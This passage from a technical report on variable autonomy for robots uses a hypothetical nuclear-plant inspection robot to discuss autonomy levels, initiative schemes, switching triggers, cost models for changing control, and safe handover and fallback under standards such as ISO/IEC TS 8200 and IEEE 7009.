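A single scale implies that each level has more autonomy than the one below. Johnson and colleagues argue that this mixes two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, or how well a machine manages without help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient, whereas the Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers tightly controlled it. Johnson and colleagues also consider a machine at level 6 that can do every part of a task but starts only when a person asks. It is fully self-sufficient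 but has no self-directedness, so a rating of "six out of ten" describes neither property.

The level of autonomy also depends on how broadly the task is defined. The cars in the Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for driverless vehicles, were fully autonomous on the course but could not have carried out an errand such as fetching groceries. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The inspection robot may be fully autonomous at driving to a valve but have no autonomy in judging whether the valve leaks.

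Another problem is that the levels describe teamwork as a series of turns. At level 6, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, yet the original table has no function for stopping. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this oversight came from describing the activity as a sequence, when the person would be watching while the computer worked. The omission would matter on a robot that the operator and the software steer together.

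Many scales also assume that the more the machine does, the less the person does or controls. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Johnson and two colleagues, calls it a myth that autonomy has one dimension. Reinmund and colleagues summarise Bradshaw's point that a more autonomous system may need just as much human control and tends to create new, mentally demanding work. For example, an operator who stops steering the inspection robot may have to check its map for errors instead.

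The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed replacing the single scale with two dimensions, human control and computer automation, which can both be high at once. For example, the inspection robot could plan a complete route, display it and let the operator redraw any part of it, even while the robot is driving. This design would be high on both dimensions, but a single scale would have to place it somewhere in the middle.

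Johnson and colleagues' last complaint is that levels do not help designers choose, because a designer has to build both level 5 and level 6 to find out which is better. They propose listing what the person and the machine need from each other at each step. If the software starts choosing an action without waiting for the operator's request, a scale of levels shows only that autonomy has increased. Their list would show that the operator can no longer direct the choice or see the alternatives. This is a useful way to find problems before building a design, although the article supports it with a worked example rather than a comparison of finished designs.

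The main defence of levels is that they are convenient shorthand. Even Johnson and colleagues allow that levels can serve as labels. A robot with variable autonomy needs labels because its operator has to know which level it is in and engineers need names for the levels. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* (2023) uses a ten-point scale, together with the four functions, to compare very different farm robots. The car industry's standard, SAE J3016, also relies on levels. Not all models of levels treat automation as a simple replacement for people, since Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that it changes what people do.

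The objections are convincing reasons not to use a number as a requirement or treat a higher number as an improvement, but they are much weaker reasons not to use a few named levels, each with a full description of who does what.

### Other meanings of autonomy

The specification needs to define even the word "autonomous". *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from four conferences and journals in the field. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Only 98 defined the term explicitly, and another 137 implied a definition. Most of the remaining papers discussed autonomy only when summarising earlier work.

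Kim and colleagues found six meanings, and some papers used more than one.

| Form of autonomy | What it measures | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far the person and the robot are both purposefully involved | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons and makes decisions | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified in advance | 18 |
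| Physical | How far it can move and act, including how long its energy lasts | 4 |
| Intentional | How far it works towards a goal that it represents internally | 3 |

The counts are approximate because only one researcher classified most of the papers. Four researchers classified 40 papers together to agree on the categories, then divided up the other 460 and consulted each other only on ambiguous cases. Even so, the range of meanings is a practical problem. If the plant asked for "a more autonomous robot", one supplier could reduce the number of commands the operator has to give, another could let the software choose the route, and a third could fit a bigger battery. Kim and colleagues suggest that such differences could also explain why one study linked more autonomy to greater trust and another to less.

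Like Shneiderman, they treat human and robot involvement as separate quantities. A remotely driven robot and a swarm of drones may both need a lot of attention from an operator, but the drones also do a lot on their own. A robot that wanders at random has no operator and no goal, yet a scale based only on human involvement would rate it as fully autonomous.

*A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* instead classifies whole systems as autonomy-changing or autonomy-sharing. In autonomy-changing systems, the level can change during a task. In autonomy-sharing systems, the person and the robot work on the task together. The person either gives high-level instructions (supervisory sharing) or controls the robot directly with help from the software (assistive sharing). The inspection robot belongs in both categories because it changes levels and its middle level is assistive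 sharing. Its highest level could also count as supervisory sharing, because the operator still picks the destination. The split is therefore more useful for describing the parts of a design than for sorting robots into two groups.

The mini-review also shows why a single autonomy level for the whole robot may not be enough. It lists 19 papers in which researchers varied the autonomy of either the moving base or the arm and kept the other still or at a fixed level. One disinfecting robot could clean only a limited area because its base did not move to extend the arm's reach. If the plant later added an arm to the inspection robot, the software might hold the base steady while the operator controlled the arm manually, and neither "manual" nor "autonomous" would describe the whole robot.

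Reviews in other fields have also started to describe autonomy in more detail. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) looks at which sensing and movement functions designers automate and which they leave to people, partly because earlier work found that researchers rarely explain why they chose a given level. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting four things about a clinical robot: what it can sense, plan or do; what its AI can recommend; how far the work can continue without human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. The fourth concerns authority, which a list of the robot's abilities would not cover.

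### A specification for the inspection robot

The team can combine these ideas in one table, with a column for each level. The first rows divide up the functions. The next rows cover permissions. They follow an early distinction by Bradshaw and colleagues, described by Reinmund and colleagues, between what a robot is able, allowed and required to do. Two more rows list what the operator and the software need from each other, as Johnson and colleagues propose. The last rows list the operating conditions (places, speeds and network quality) for which the plant has approved each level.

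| | Remote driving | Shared control | Autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensing the surroundings** | Operator, by camera | Operator, by camera; software, by distance sensors | Software; operator may watch the camera |
| **Choosing the destination** | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| **Choosing the path** | Operator | Operator, with software corrections near obstacles | Software |
| **Steering** | Operator | Both; software prevails within 30 cm of an obstacle | Software |
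| **Stopping** | Operator | Either | Either |
| **Judging the state of pipes and valves** | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| **Software may** | Limit the speed | Slow down, stop, or turn up to 20 degrees off the operator's course | Choose any route within the approved area |
| **Software must** | Pass on steering commands unchanged | Signal every correction | Show the route before setting off |
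| **Software may not** | Steer | Choose a destination | Enter an unmapped room |
| **Operator needs from software** | Live images and the current delay | Notice of each correction and its cause | Progress, and the reason for any stop |
| **Software needs from operator** | Continuous steering | A direction, and warning of obstacles that the sensors miss | A destination, and news of any closed areas |
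| **Approved places** | Whole site | Gaps at least 20 cm wider than the robot | Mapped corridors with nobody in them |
| **Top speed** | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| **Longest round-trip radio delay** | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds | No limit, because the software runs on board |

The numbers are invented to show how much detail is needed. The plant would have to set its own numbers through trials with its operators, its radio link and its pipework. The plant should also list anything the robot must never do, whatever its level of autonomy, such as opening a valve.

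An assessor could check most of these entries directly. In shared control, for example, they could steer the robot towards a pipe and measure how far the software turns it. The steering entry needs the 30 cm rule because "both" alone does not specify what happens when the operator pushes the joystick towards a pipe and the software turns away. A buyer could also compare two suppliers' robots row by row, even if the suppliers used different names for their levels.

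The table can also show where the robot has no approved level of autonomy. Suppose it needs to inspect an unmapped pump room where the radio delay is 0.6 seconds. The delay is too long for remote driving or shared control, and autonomous navigation is limited to mapped corridors. The plant would have to improve the radio link, or map the room and approve it for autonomous navigation, or keep the robot out.

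## Deciding who may change the level and what triggers a change

The specification records what the operator and the software do at each level of autonomy, but not how the inspection robot gets from one level to another. The team still has to decide who may change the level and what should trigger a change. These are separate decisions, because a weak radio signal could lead either the software or the operator to make the change.

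### Human, system and mixed initiative

Under human initiative, the operator makes every change, but the software may still give advice. Reinmund and colleagues describe a design by Bush and colleagues in which the robot predicts how likely it is to reach its goal and requests a change when its chances look poor. The operator can refuse, so it is clear who chose the level, but the design fails if the operator misses the request or the robot has no signal to send it. Schaefer and colleagues found that operators were more likely to adjust a robot's autonomy when they knew the interface, so a new operator might keep driving the inspection robot by hand long after an experienced one would have switched.

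Under system initiative, software called a control switcher changes the level. Doroodgar and colleagues built one that learns from experience and assigns each task to the person or the robot, depending on which it predicts will be more efficient. The operator no longer has to think about levels, but must still be present and ready to take over when the software returns control, perhaps after a long period of watching.

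Mixed initiative is attractive for a nuclear plant mainly because the operator and the software can cover for each other, but its drawback is that they may disagree. The software can act if the link fails or the operator falls ill, and the operator can overrule the software if it misjudges the situation.

### Experiments on initiative

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin compared these arrangements first with a simulated robot and then with a real one. Both robots had two levels of autonomy, remote driving and autonomous navigation.

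In the simulation, 16 people took a robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise spoiled the robot's laser readings, which made autonomous navigation worse. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes on cards matched, which made it hard to keep driving. A good operator or control switcher would therefore use remote driving in the noisy area and autonomous navigation during the card task.

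The physical experiment took place in a university building in Birmingham. Twelve people searched three areas for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for victims, then marked what they found on a floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

The table gives the averages. Workload is the score on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means more work.

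| | Remote driving only | Human initiative | System initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation: time to finish** | Not compared | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| **Simulation: workload** | Not compared | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| **Simulation: changes of level** | None possible | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| **Real robot: time to finish** | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | Not tested | 349.5 s |
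| **Real robot: workload** | 38.9 | 25.9 | Not tested | 29.9 |
| **Real robot: changes of level** | None possible | 9.1 | Not tested | 15.1 |

In the simulation, mixed initiative was significantly faster than human initiative and involved less work. But the human-initiative results came from an experiment with the same people in the same arena seven months earlier, so they may have done better the second time because they had practised. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that system initiative also beat human initiative, and that practice at timing the changes cannot explain that result because operators under system initiative could not change the level. Practice at steering through the maze or comparing shapes could still explain it.

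The software also made few of the changes under mixed initiative, averaging 1.3 of 13.6, and for 4 of the 16 people it made none. So few changes seem unlikely to have saved 44 seconds by themselves. Knowing that the software would step in may have helped by letting operators concentrate on the cards. One participant said that even a neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

The physical experiment controlled better for the effects of practice, because each person tried all three arrangements and the researchers varied the order. Human initiative was significantly faster than remote driving, and mixed initiative was not significantly different from either. The advantage seen in the simulation had disappeared, though a sample of 12 people is too small to show that human and mixed initiative work equally well. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) examines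 the effects of practice, with operators searching for a victim under human or mixed initiative while doing a demanding second task.

The best reason for letting software change the level is that the operator may be unable to. Neither experiment tested this situation, because no operator completely lost contact with the robot or had to leave the controls.

A teleoperation study from Bar-Ilan University, *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), compared human and system initiative in a simulated office. The robot switched between remote driving and a level at which the operator only monitored it. System initiative made the work more efficient and less demanding than human initiative, but operators' perceived situation awareness was poorer. Lower perceived awareness does not necessarily mean that operators knew less about the situation.

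The lower workload under system initiative agrees with Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's simulation. Its value depends on what the operator must do next. The plant might accept an operator who only vaguely knows where the inspection robot is if the robot always finishes its route by itself. But if the software may hand over control in a cramped pump room, the plant would probably do better to give up some efficiency to keep the operator aware of the robot's location.

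### Conflicts for control

The results from the real robot make more sense in light of how the control switcher worked. It compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would achieve on the same map with no unexpected obstacles. The difference is the error. Because a single bad reading could be noise, the software kept a running average:

*new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous average*

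In the original version, the software changed the level whenever this average passed 0.07 metres per second. If a robot making perfect progress stopped, the error would jump to 0.1 metres per second, the largest value the design allows, and the average would pass the threshold on the 20th reading. The researchers chose both numbers by replaying recordings of earlier operators and finding the values that best reproduced when those operators changed the level.

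This version changed the level far too often in a small pilot. Its replacement graded the error as small, medium or large, with overlapping boundaries, and changed the level only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing. A reversing robot is often getting out of a tight spot, which is a bad time to take over.

This worked well in the simulation but not in the building. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, although the planned route went only to the middle of the room. The software registered poor progress and switched to autonomous navigation, and the operators switched back. The same thing happened to operators trying to squeeze past the box. Participants said they felt restricted and found the software intrusive at times.

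The number of changes fits this account. Under mixed initiative, the level changed 15.1 times on average. The software made 3.4 of those changes and the operators made about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only the operators could change the level. The extra changes may well have been attempts to take control back. Runs in which the software made more changes took longer, but that could be because it stepped in more often for operators who were already struggling.

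After each change, the software had to wait a couple of seconds before making another. This did not prevent the conflicts, probably because reading a sign takes longer than that. The researchers suggest having the software predict what the operator is trying to do, explain its changes, or negotiate. In a negotiation, the operator could refuse to give up control halfway through a manoeuvre, and the software could insist in an emergency.

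The plant should expect this problem, because an inspection robot's job is to stop and look closely at things. An "inspecting" button that suspends the speed trigger would be a simple remedy, but operators would have to remember to press it.

### Four kinds of trigger

Triggers from the task, the operator, the robot's own systems and the environment need different measurements and go wrong in different ways.

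**Task triggers** respond to progress, difficulty or the chance of failure. De Visser and Parasuraman's system became more autonomous as one operator supervised more vehicles. Mostafa and colleagues measured a task's complexity by counting the actions it requires. A count like this would rate driving down a corridor with twelve gentle turns as harder than judging whether one valve is leaking. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), people played robots doing chores and chose how much autonomy to use. They mostly chose full autonomy for easy jobs, but some switched to partial autonomy when deciding whether an object was rubbish, because they wanted a person to confirm the decision. Putting toys away was about as physically demanding, so a trigger based only on physical difficulty would have missed the reason for the switch.

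*Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* describes a task trigger by Conlon and colleagues that avoids some of this guesswork. The robot keeps checking how well its model of the world matches what happens. If the match is poor, the robot makes a fuller estimate of its chances of completing the mission and reports that estimate to the operator, who decides on the level. The inspection robot could use this trigger to warn that a corridor no longer looks like its map. The trigger would not help with a danger the model leaves out entirely, such as a valve that looks normal but is too hot to approach.

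**Operator triggers** change the autonomy level based on the operator's condition or skill. Zhao and colleagues used eye trackers and wristbands to estimate mental effort and stress, while Lewis and colleagues gave the robot more autonomy when the operator's commands resembled a novice's. But an operator who is concentrating hard and steering well could look much like one who is overwhelmed, so the software might take over from someone who doesn't need help. An expert with an unusual driving style could also look like a beginner.

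The operator's own judgement can also trigger a change of level, and it isn't always based on performance. In Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's simulation, people who changed the level often under human initiative also did so under mixed initiative, with a correlation of 0.85. How often they changed it was unrelated to how well they performed. Some of the changes probably reflected habit or a preference for being in control.

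**System triggers** respond to the robot's performance. Some detect outright failures, which is simple but may come too late. Others, such as the speed error, track gradual decline. Ramesh and colleagues proposed combining several "robot vitals", including changes in signal strength, the gap between expected and actual speed, and the error in the robot's estimate of its position. A combined score is less likely to trigger a change because of one noisy reading, but depending on how the team weights the vitals, it could also remain acceptable when one of them is alarming.

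**Environment triggers** respond to the surroundings, such as obstacles, weather or an unfamiliar room. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing operators information about the surroundings helps them change the level sooner. Operators searched a mock disaster site with a real robot for five minutes while also comparing pairs of shapes. In one of two trials, the screen displayed scores from 0 to 1 for signs of human activity, radiation and laser noise, and a sound played when a score rose. The analysis covered 14 of the 16 participants.

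With the scores on display, operators changed the level sooner (p = 0.040) and reported less workload (p = 0.007). They did not find significantly more victims, and how often they changed the level did not differ significantly. The researchers did not correct for making 12 comparisons because they considered the study exploratory. Neither result would pass a strict correction, which requires a p-value below about 0.004. The training had also advised people to switch to remote driving when the situation changed, so the study measured how quickly they acted on an alarm, but not whether they were right to act. One of the two people excluded from the analysis had refused to use autonomous navigation at all, and a real plant may well have operators who do the same.

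Triggers can also conflict. Suppose the inspection robot enters a room where radiation disturbs its laser and thick walls delay its signal. The laser noise is a reason to switch to remote driving, but the delay is a reason to switch to autonomous navigation. The team needs a rule for which trigger takes priority, and the robot needs a fallback if neither level is safe.

### Language models as control switchers

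A language model could replace fixed triggers by interpreting what the operator says. Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy*, had 12 people complete simple tasks in virtual reality by talking to three simulated robots, each controlled by its own copy of GPT-4. The model turned each request into a call to one of the functions the robot could perform. The researchers chose function calls after an earlier attempt in which the model did not keep to their defined vocabulary.

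Most participants gave short commands and rarely explored what the robots could understand. Those who did explore had more natural conversations. The study was mainly about how people talk to such robots, so it did not test whether a language model chooses the right level at the right moment.

*Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* summarises the technical problems with making a language model the only controller. The model's output is not fully predictable, so the same request could lead to different actions, and a model in the cloud responds with a delay. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes, but a better model in the cloud would still depend on the connection. If the inspection robot relied on the cloud to change levels, it would lose that ability when the link failed, which is when it would most need to switch to autonomous navigation.

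*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* gives language models a smaller role. The operator says what they want done, the models draw up and check a plan, and a conventional algorithm removes any remaining format and consistency errors. The robots do not move until the operator approves. In a pilot with 14 requests, the average time to action was 198 seconds, against roughly 300 for planning by hand, and the average workload score was low, at 15. The pilot included no other interface for comparison, so these results may not be due to the language models. A delay of about three minutes is acceptable when planning how to take a battery apart, but far too long when a robot is about to hit a pipe.

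*Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes adding explicit logical rules to a control switcher that learns. On the inspection robot, a rule could forbid autonomous navigation in unmapped rooms, even if a learned or language-based switcher recommended it. An assessor could check such a rule by reading it, but could not check a large model's behaviour that way.

### Calculating whether a change is worthwhile

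A simple threshold ignores the cost of the change itself. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) includes this cost in a model that treats the operator and the software as a team that minimizes its total cost. Only one team member is in control at a time, so the model covers traded control but not shared control.

In a simplified form, the model uses five quantities:

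- *S* is the expected cost of the rest of the task if the software has control next.
- *O* is the expected cost of the rest of the task if the operator has control next.
- *h* is what a change costs the operator, for example in attention.
- *a* is what a change costs the software.
- *p* is the probability that the operator really does override the software when an override is called for. A tired or very trusting operator has a low *p*.

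When the software is in control, the team has three sensible options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The software keeps control | *S* |
| The operator overrides the software | *h* + *pO* + (1 − *p*)*S* |
| Both agree to hand control to the operator | *h* + *a* + *O* |

Let *D* = *S* − *O*, the saving from having the operator in control. When the software is in control, an override is better than no change if *D* > *h*/*p*, and an agreed handover is better than no change if *D* > *h* + *a*. When the operator is in control, the software cannot take control without agreement, and an agreed handover is better than no change only if *O* − *S* > *h* + *a*.

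Banik and Hovakimyan use *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2 in their example. With an alert operator (*p* = 0.7), an override is worthwhile once the saving exceeds 0.43. With an inattentive one (*p* = 0.3), the saving would have to exceed 1, so it is better for the software to ask for help, which is worthwhile from 0.5. The two thresholds are equal at *p* = *h*/(*h* + *a*), or 0.6 here. If the operator is less likely than that to step in, the designers should not rely on overrides, and Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator or making changes easier. They would estimate *p* from how often the operator overrides the software when there is an opportunity.

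A team that uses the model should compare the three costs directly. The paper's switching conditions omit the comparison with *h* + *a* when the software is in control, so following them does not always lead to the lowest-cost option for an inattentive operator.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a set height and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Their method had a cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always had control and 45.6 when the software always did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although they report 35% and 47% in their conclusion. A simple rule that gave the human control whenever the tracking error was large had the highest cost, 55.3. It changed control less often than their method, 0.9 times per run against 1.8, so the timing of changes mattered more than keeping them few.

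The researchers also simulated the human, choosing the values of *p* themselves and giving them to the method. Each run lasted three seconds, which leaves a real person very little time to notice a problem, decide what to do and take over. The model sets out the decision clearly, but nobody has yet shown that it improves real operators' work.

### A simpler case

The plant could make a rougher calculation with a few numbers. Suppose the inspection robot is approaching a cluttered passage under autonomous navigation, with a 5% chance of getting stuck. If the operator drives, the chance is 2%. The plant rates the lost time and recovery from getting stuck at 100, in whatever units it uses.

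Staying with autonomous navigation has an expected cost of 5% of 100, which is 5. Changing to remote driving has an expected cost of 2, plus the cost of the change. If the change costs 2, the total is 4 and the robot should change. If the change costs 4, perhaps because the operator is busy with another robot, the total is 6 and the robot should stay autonomous. The two options are equal when the change costs 3. In general, a change is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of failure, multiplied by the cost of failure, is greater than the cost of changing.

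The inputs to this calculation are hard to measure, and small errors in them can change the result. If the chance of getting stuck under autonomous navigation were 3.5%, the operator would save only 1.5, and even a switching cost of 2 would be too high. By a conventional statistical calculation, a plant would need nearly 600 trial runs at each level to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 2% one. Few plants will run that many for one passage, so most of these numbers will be estimates.

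### Preventing rapid switching

Changing to whichever level looks better at each moment can be worse than never changing. Suppose a route has four stretches, and each change of level adds a loss of 1. The expected loss from failure is 2 on every stretch when the operator is in control, and 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5 when the software is. A robot that starts in autonomous navigation and always picks the level with the lower expected loss would change on every stretch. Its failure losses would total 7 (2 + 1.5 + 2 + 1.5), and the four changes would bring that to 11. If it stayed in autonomous navigation throughout, the total would be 8.

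The solution is to leave a margin between the thresholds for handing over control and taking it back. The robot should hand control to the operator only if the software's cost rises above 3, and take it back only if the cost falls below 1. Between those values, whoever has control keeps it. In this example the robot would never change level. Banik and Hovakimyan's model has a margin built in, because a change in either direction has to reduce the cost by at least as much as the change itself adds.

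A margin can also be too cautious. If the software's cost stayed at 2.9 for ten stretches, a robot with this margin would never call the operator, and its total cost would be 29. One change at the start would have reduced the total to 21. The comparison should therefore cover the part of the route over which the conditions are likely to last, which is why the model uses the cost of the rest of the task.

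A margin prevents changes of level caused by small or noisy differences, but it does not resolve disagreements between the operator and the software. When an operator in Birmingham stopped to read a sign, the robot was making no progress towards the software's goal, and a wider margin would not have helped the software detect that the goal had changed. A margin wide enough to prevent a change when the robot was stationary for a good reason would also prevent one when the operator had stopped paying attention.

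### Fixing the levels in advance

The team could avoid most of these calculations by choosing the levels before the mission. Reinmund and colleagues describe Small and colleagues' "Assigned Responsibility", in which the designers divide a task into segments and give each a level of autonomy. The robot monitors its progress and changes level as it moves between segments.

For the inspection robot, the plan could specify autonomous navigation along the main corridor, shared control through the pump room and remote driving beside the valves. The operator would know when to expect each change and make fewer decisions during the mission. The plant could also show a regulator exactly where it permits autonomous navigation. Small and colleagues argue for this approach on similar grounds, saying it reduces mental effort and lets designers account for legal and ethical limits.

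The plan still needs a trigger, because the robot has to detect the end of a segment. If its position estimate is wrong by two metres, it might start shared control after it has entered the pump room. The plan would also keep the robot in autonomous navigation if debris blocked the corridor, even though a person would handle the situation better.

Changing levels in response to events copes better with surprises than setting them in advance, but makes the robot less predictable. Romay and colleagues and Mostafa and colleagues combined the two approaches by setting a level for each segment and letting the operator adjust it during the mission. This seems the best starting point for the inspection robot, since the plant's staff know its layout well but cannot foresee every obstruction. The software could be allowed to change the level only when it loses contact with the operator. That would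 keep the main benefit of mixed initiative and avoid most conflicts between the operator and the software.

### Values that the guidelines leave open

None of the openly available broad guidelines sets a threshold, margin or waiting time for changing the level during a job. The numbers in the ARC proposal determine only which level a site may authorise. The NASA and Manchester catalogue comes closest to settling who may change the level, by requiring that an operator can always override the automation. This requirement would rule out pure system initiative but leave a choice between human and mixed initiative.

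Each team therefore chooses its own values, and reasonable choices can lead to opposite behaviour. In the earlier example of the cluttered passage, with a switching cost of 4, a team that sets the cost of getting stuck at 100 would let the robot continue, because staying has a cost of 5 and changing has a cost of 6. A team that sets it at 200 would call the operator, because the cost of staying rises to 10 and the cost of changing to only 8.

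Such differences in settings also make research harder to interpret. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin's original threshold was unusable, but their revised rules worked well in the simulation. If they had stopped after the pilot, they might have concluded that mixed initiative does not work. When two studies disagree about which kind of initiative is better, the cause may be the control switcher's settings.

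A useful guideline would require each team to publish its thresholds, margins and assumed costs, and to explain how it arrived at them. The plant could then ask both suppliers what their robots would do at the passage before buying either. Prescribing the numbers would not solve the problem, because the threshold of 0.07 metres per second came from one robot with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second and a particular group of operators, and it failed even with that robot.

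## Handing over control and failing safely

Even when a control switcher chooses the right level of autonomy at the right moment, someone still has to take over. Suppose the inspection robot is driving itself to a valve when it comes to a fallen cable tray. The software finds no way past and calls the operator, who is talking to a colleague and needs a few seconds to understand what is happening. The team's robustness depends heavily on what the robot does in those seconds, and on what it does if the operator never answers.

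### A transfer of control, step by step

A transfer of control from the software to the operator follows the steps below, whoever starts it. The last step is necessary only if nobody responds.

| Step | On the inspection robot | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software finds that it cannot plan a path past the tray | It mistakes the tray for a shadow and drives on |
| Request | An alarm sounds and the screen shows the obstacle | The radio link drops the message, or the alarm sounds like a dozen routine ones |
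| Regaining awareness | The operator works out where the robot is, which way it faces and what is in front of it | The operator looks at the wrong camera |
| Acceptance | The operator presses a button to take control | The operator presses it out of habit, before looking |
| Confirmation | The software releases the steering, and the screen shows the new level | The operator thinks the software is still avoiding obstacles |
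| Fallback | After a set time without an answer, the robot backs away and stops | It stops in a doorway that people need as an exit |

Regaining awareness is the hardest step to check. Pressing a button proves that the operator is present, but not that they understand the situation. The team could require the operator to mark the obstacle on the camera image before the software releases the steering. That would be better evidence of awareness, but it would slow every transfer, including urgent ones.

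Confirmation is also difficult because a transfer has two steps that may not happen together. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) calls these disengagement, when one controller releases functions such as steering, and engagement, when another takes them over. If the software disengages before the operator engages, nobody is steering, and if the operator engages first, both are. The specification also defines an "atomic operation", which happens either completely or not at all. A transfer of steering should work this way, so that a lost message leaves the software steering.

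No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that the robot and the operator agree on who has control, because the last message might always have been lost. The usual remedy is to keep the authoritative record of who has control on the robot. The operator's screen shows only what the robot has reported, and the robot starts its fallback if the operator's signal stops arriving.

Handing control back to the software needs similar care. If the operator has steered the robot into an unmapped room, the software should refuse to start autonomous navigation and tell the operator why.

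### What TS 8200 and IEEE 7009 cover

TS 8200 applies to all AI systems, not just robots. ISO/IEC say it covers observing and changing the system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, uncertainty during a transfer, and ways to verify and validate the result.

Under the specification, a system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Designers should define states that last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe, and that the system can enter through defined operations. On the inspection robot, "waiting for the operator" should therefore be a separate, logged state rather than just a pause in autonomous navigation.

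The specification describes returning the system to its original state if a change of state fails, so that it can try again or stay there. This would not help the robot at the cable tray, because its original state was the autonomous navigation that had just failed. The robot needs a fallback, which gives it a different state to enter.

Handing over control takes time, space and energy, and can have side effects. According to the introduction, a transfer should ideally stay within "reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". The plant would have to decide what is reasonable. The software may lack information on whether the operator is ready, and the operator may not know what the software was about to do. The verification clauses cover functional and non-functional testing. For the inspection robot, a functional test could check that the button transfers the steering, and a non-functional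 test could measure how long the transfer takes on a poor link.

The specification defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions, and gives interrupted communication as a possible cause. It also defines a safe state as one without loss of control, which causes trouble for robots that work out of contact. Under a literal reading, an inspection robot that loses its signal and parks itself in an empty bay might not be in a safe state, even though its fallback worked as intended. The team could avoid this problem by naming the fallback software as the controller, since the specification allows a controller to be something other than a person.

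IEEE 7009, published in 2024, focuses on the fallback. Its scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying an autonomous system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. It also includes instructions for improving a system that performs badly. The standard could help the plant compare two suppliers' robots if both suppliers tested under the same operating conditions. The plant would still have to decide where its robots may stop, because that depends on its exits, radiation levels and traffic.

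### How long people take to respond

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley wrote in 2017 that as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people supervising it become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over when they have to. She called this the automation conundrum. Improving the inspection robot's software could therefore make the remaining transfers of control more dangerous.

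Whether the improvement is still worthwhile depends on how much more often an out-of-practice operator mishandles a transfer. Suppose better software cuts the transfers from 100 a month to 10, and the operator used to mishandle 2% of them, or two a month. If the operator now mishandles 10%, the total falls to one a month. If the figure is 30%, the total rises to three, and the plant is worse off than before. The break-even point is 20%. These figures are invented, but a plant could collect real ones by staging transfers at unexpected times.

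Most measurements of how long people take to resume control come from driving. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from an automated car. The averages in individual experiments ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the alert included sound or vibration, not just an on-screen message. Drivers holding a phone or tablet were slower.

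These takeover times usually end when the driver first steers or brakes. The driver may not understand the situation by then, and a quick response can be wrong.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, took effect in 2021 and gives drivers more time to take over than the average driver needs. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request starts unless there is a severe failure. The car has to keep driving itself in the meantime, so the rule depends on the software detecting its limits well in advance.

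The plant should not simply adopt the figures for drivers. A driver sits in the car, feels it move and can look around. The inspection robot's operator may have been watching another robot and relies on a camera feed that may be delayed, so regaining awareness could take much longer. However, a slow robot in an empty corridor can usually stop and wait safely, which a car on a motorway cannot. The causes of slow responses seem more likely to apply to robot operators than the times do. Operators who are busy with something else will probably respond more slowly, and they will probably notice a sound sooner than a message on a screen.

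Other fields offer few figures to use instead. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* found that most research on these robots assumes static and known surroundings, where difficult transfers should be rare. It also describes some useful ways to avoid or prepare for difficult transfers. One robot switches to another sensor by itself if the first fails, and a giant excavator requests help when it calculates that its chance of success is low.

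### How far the robot travels before anyone takes over

The distance that a robot covers during a transfer is easy to calculate:

*distance = speed × (communication delay + takeover time)*

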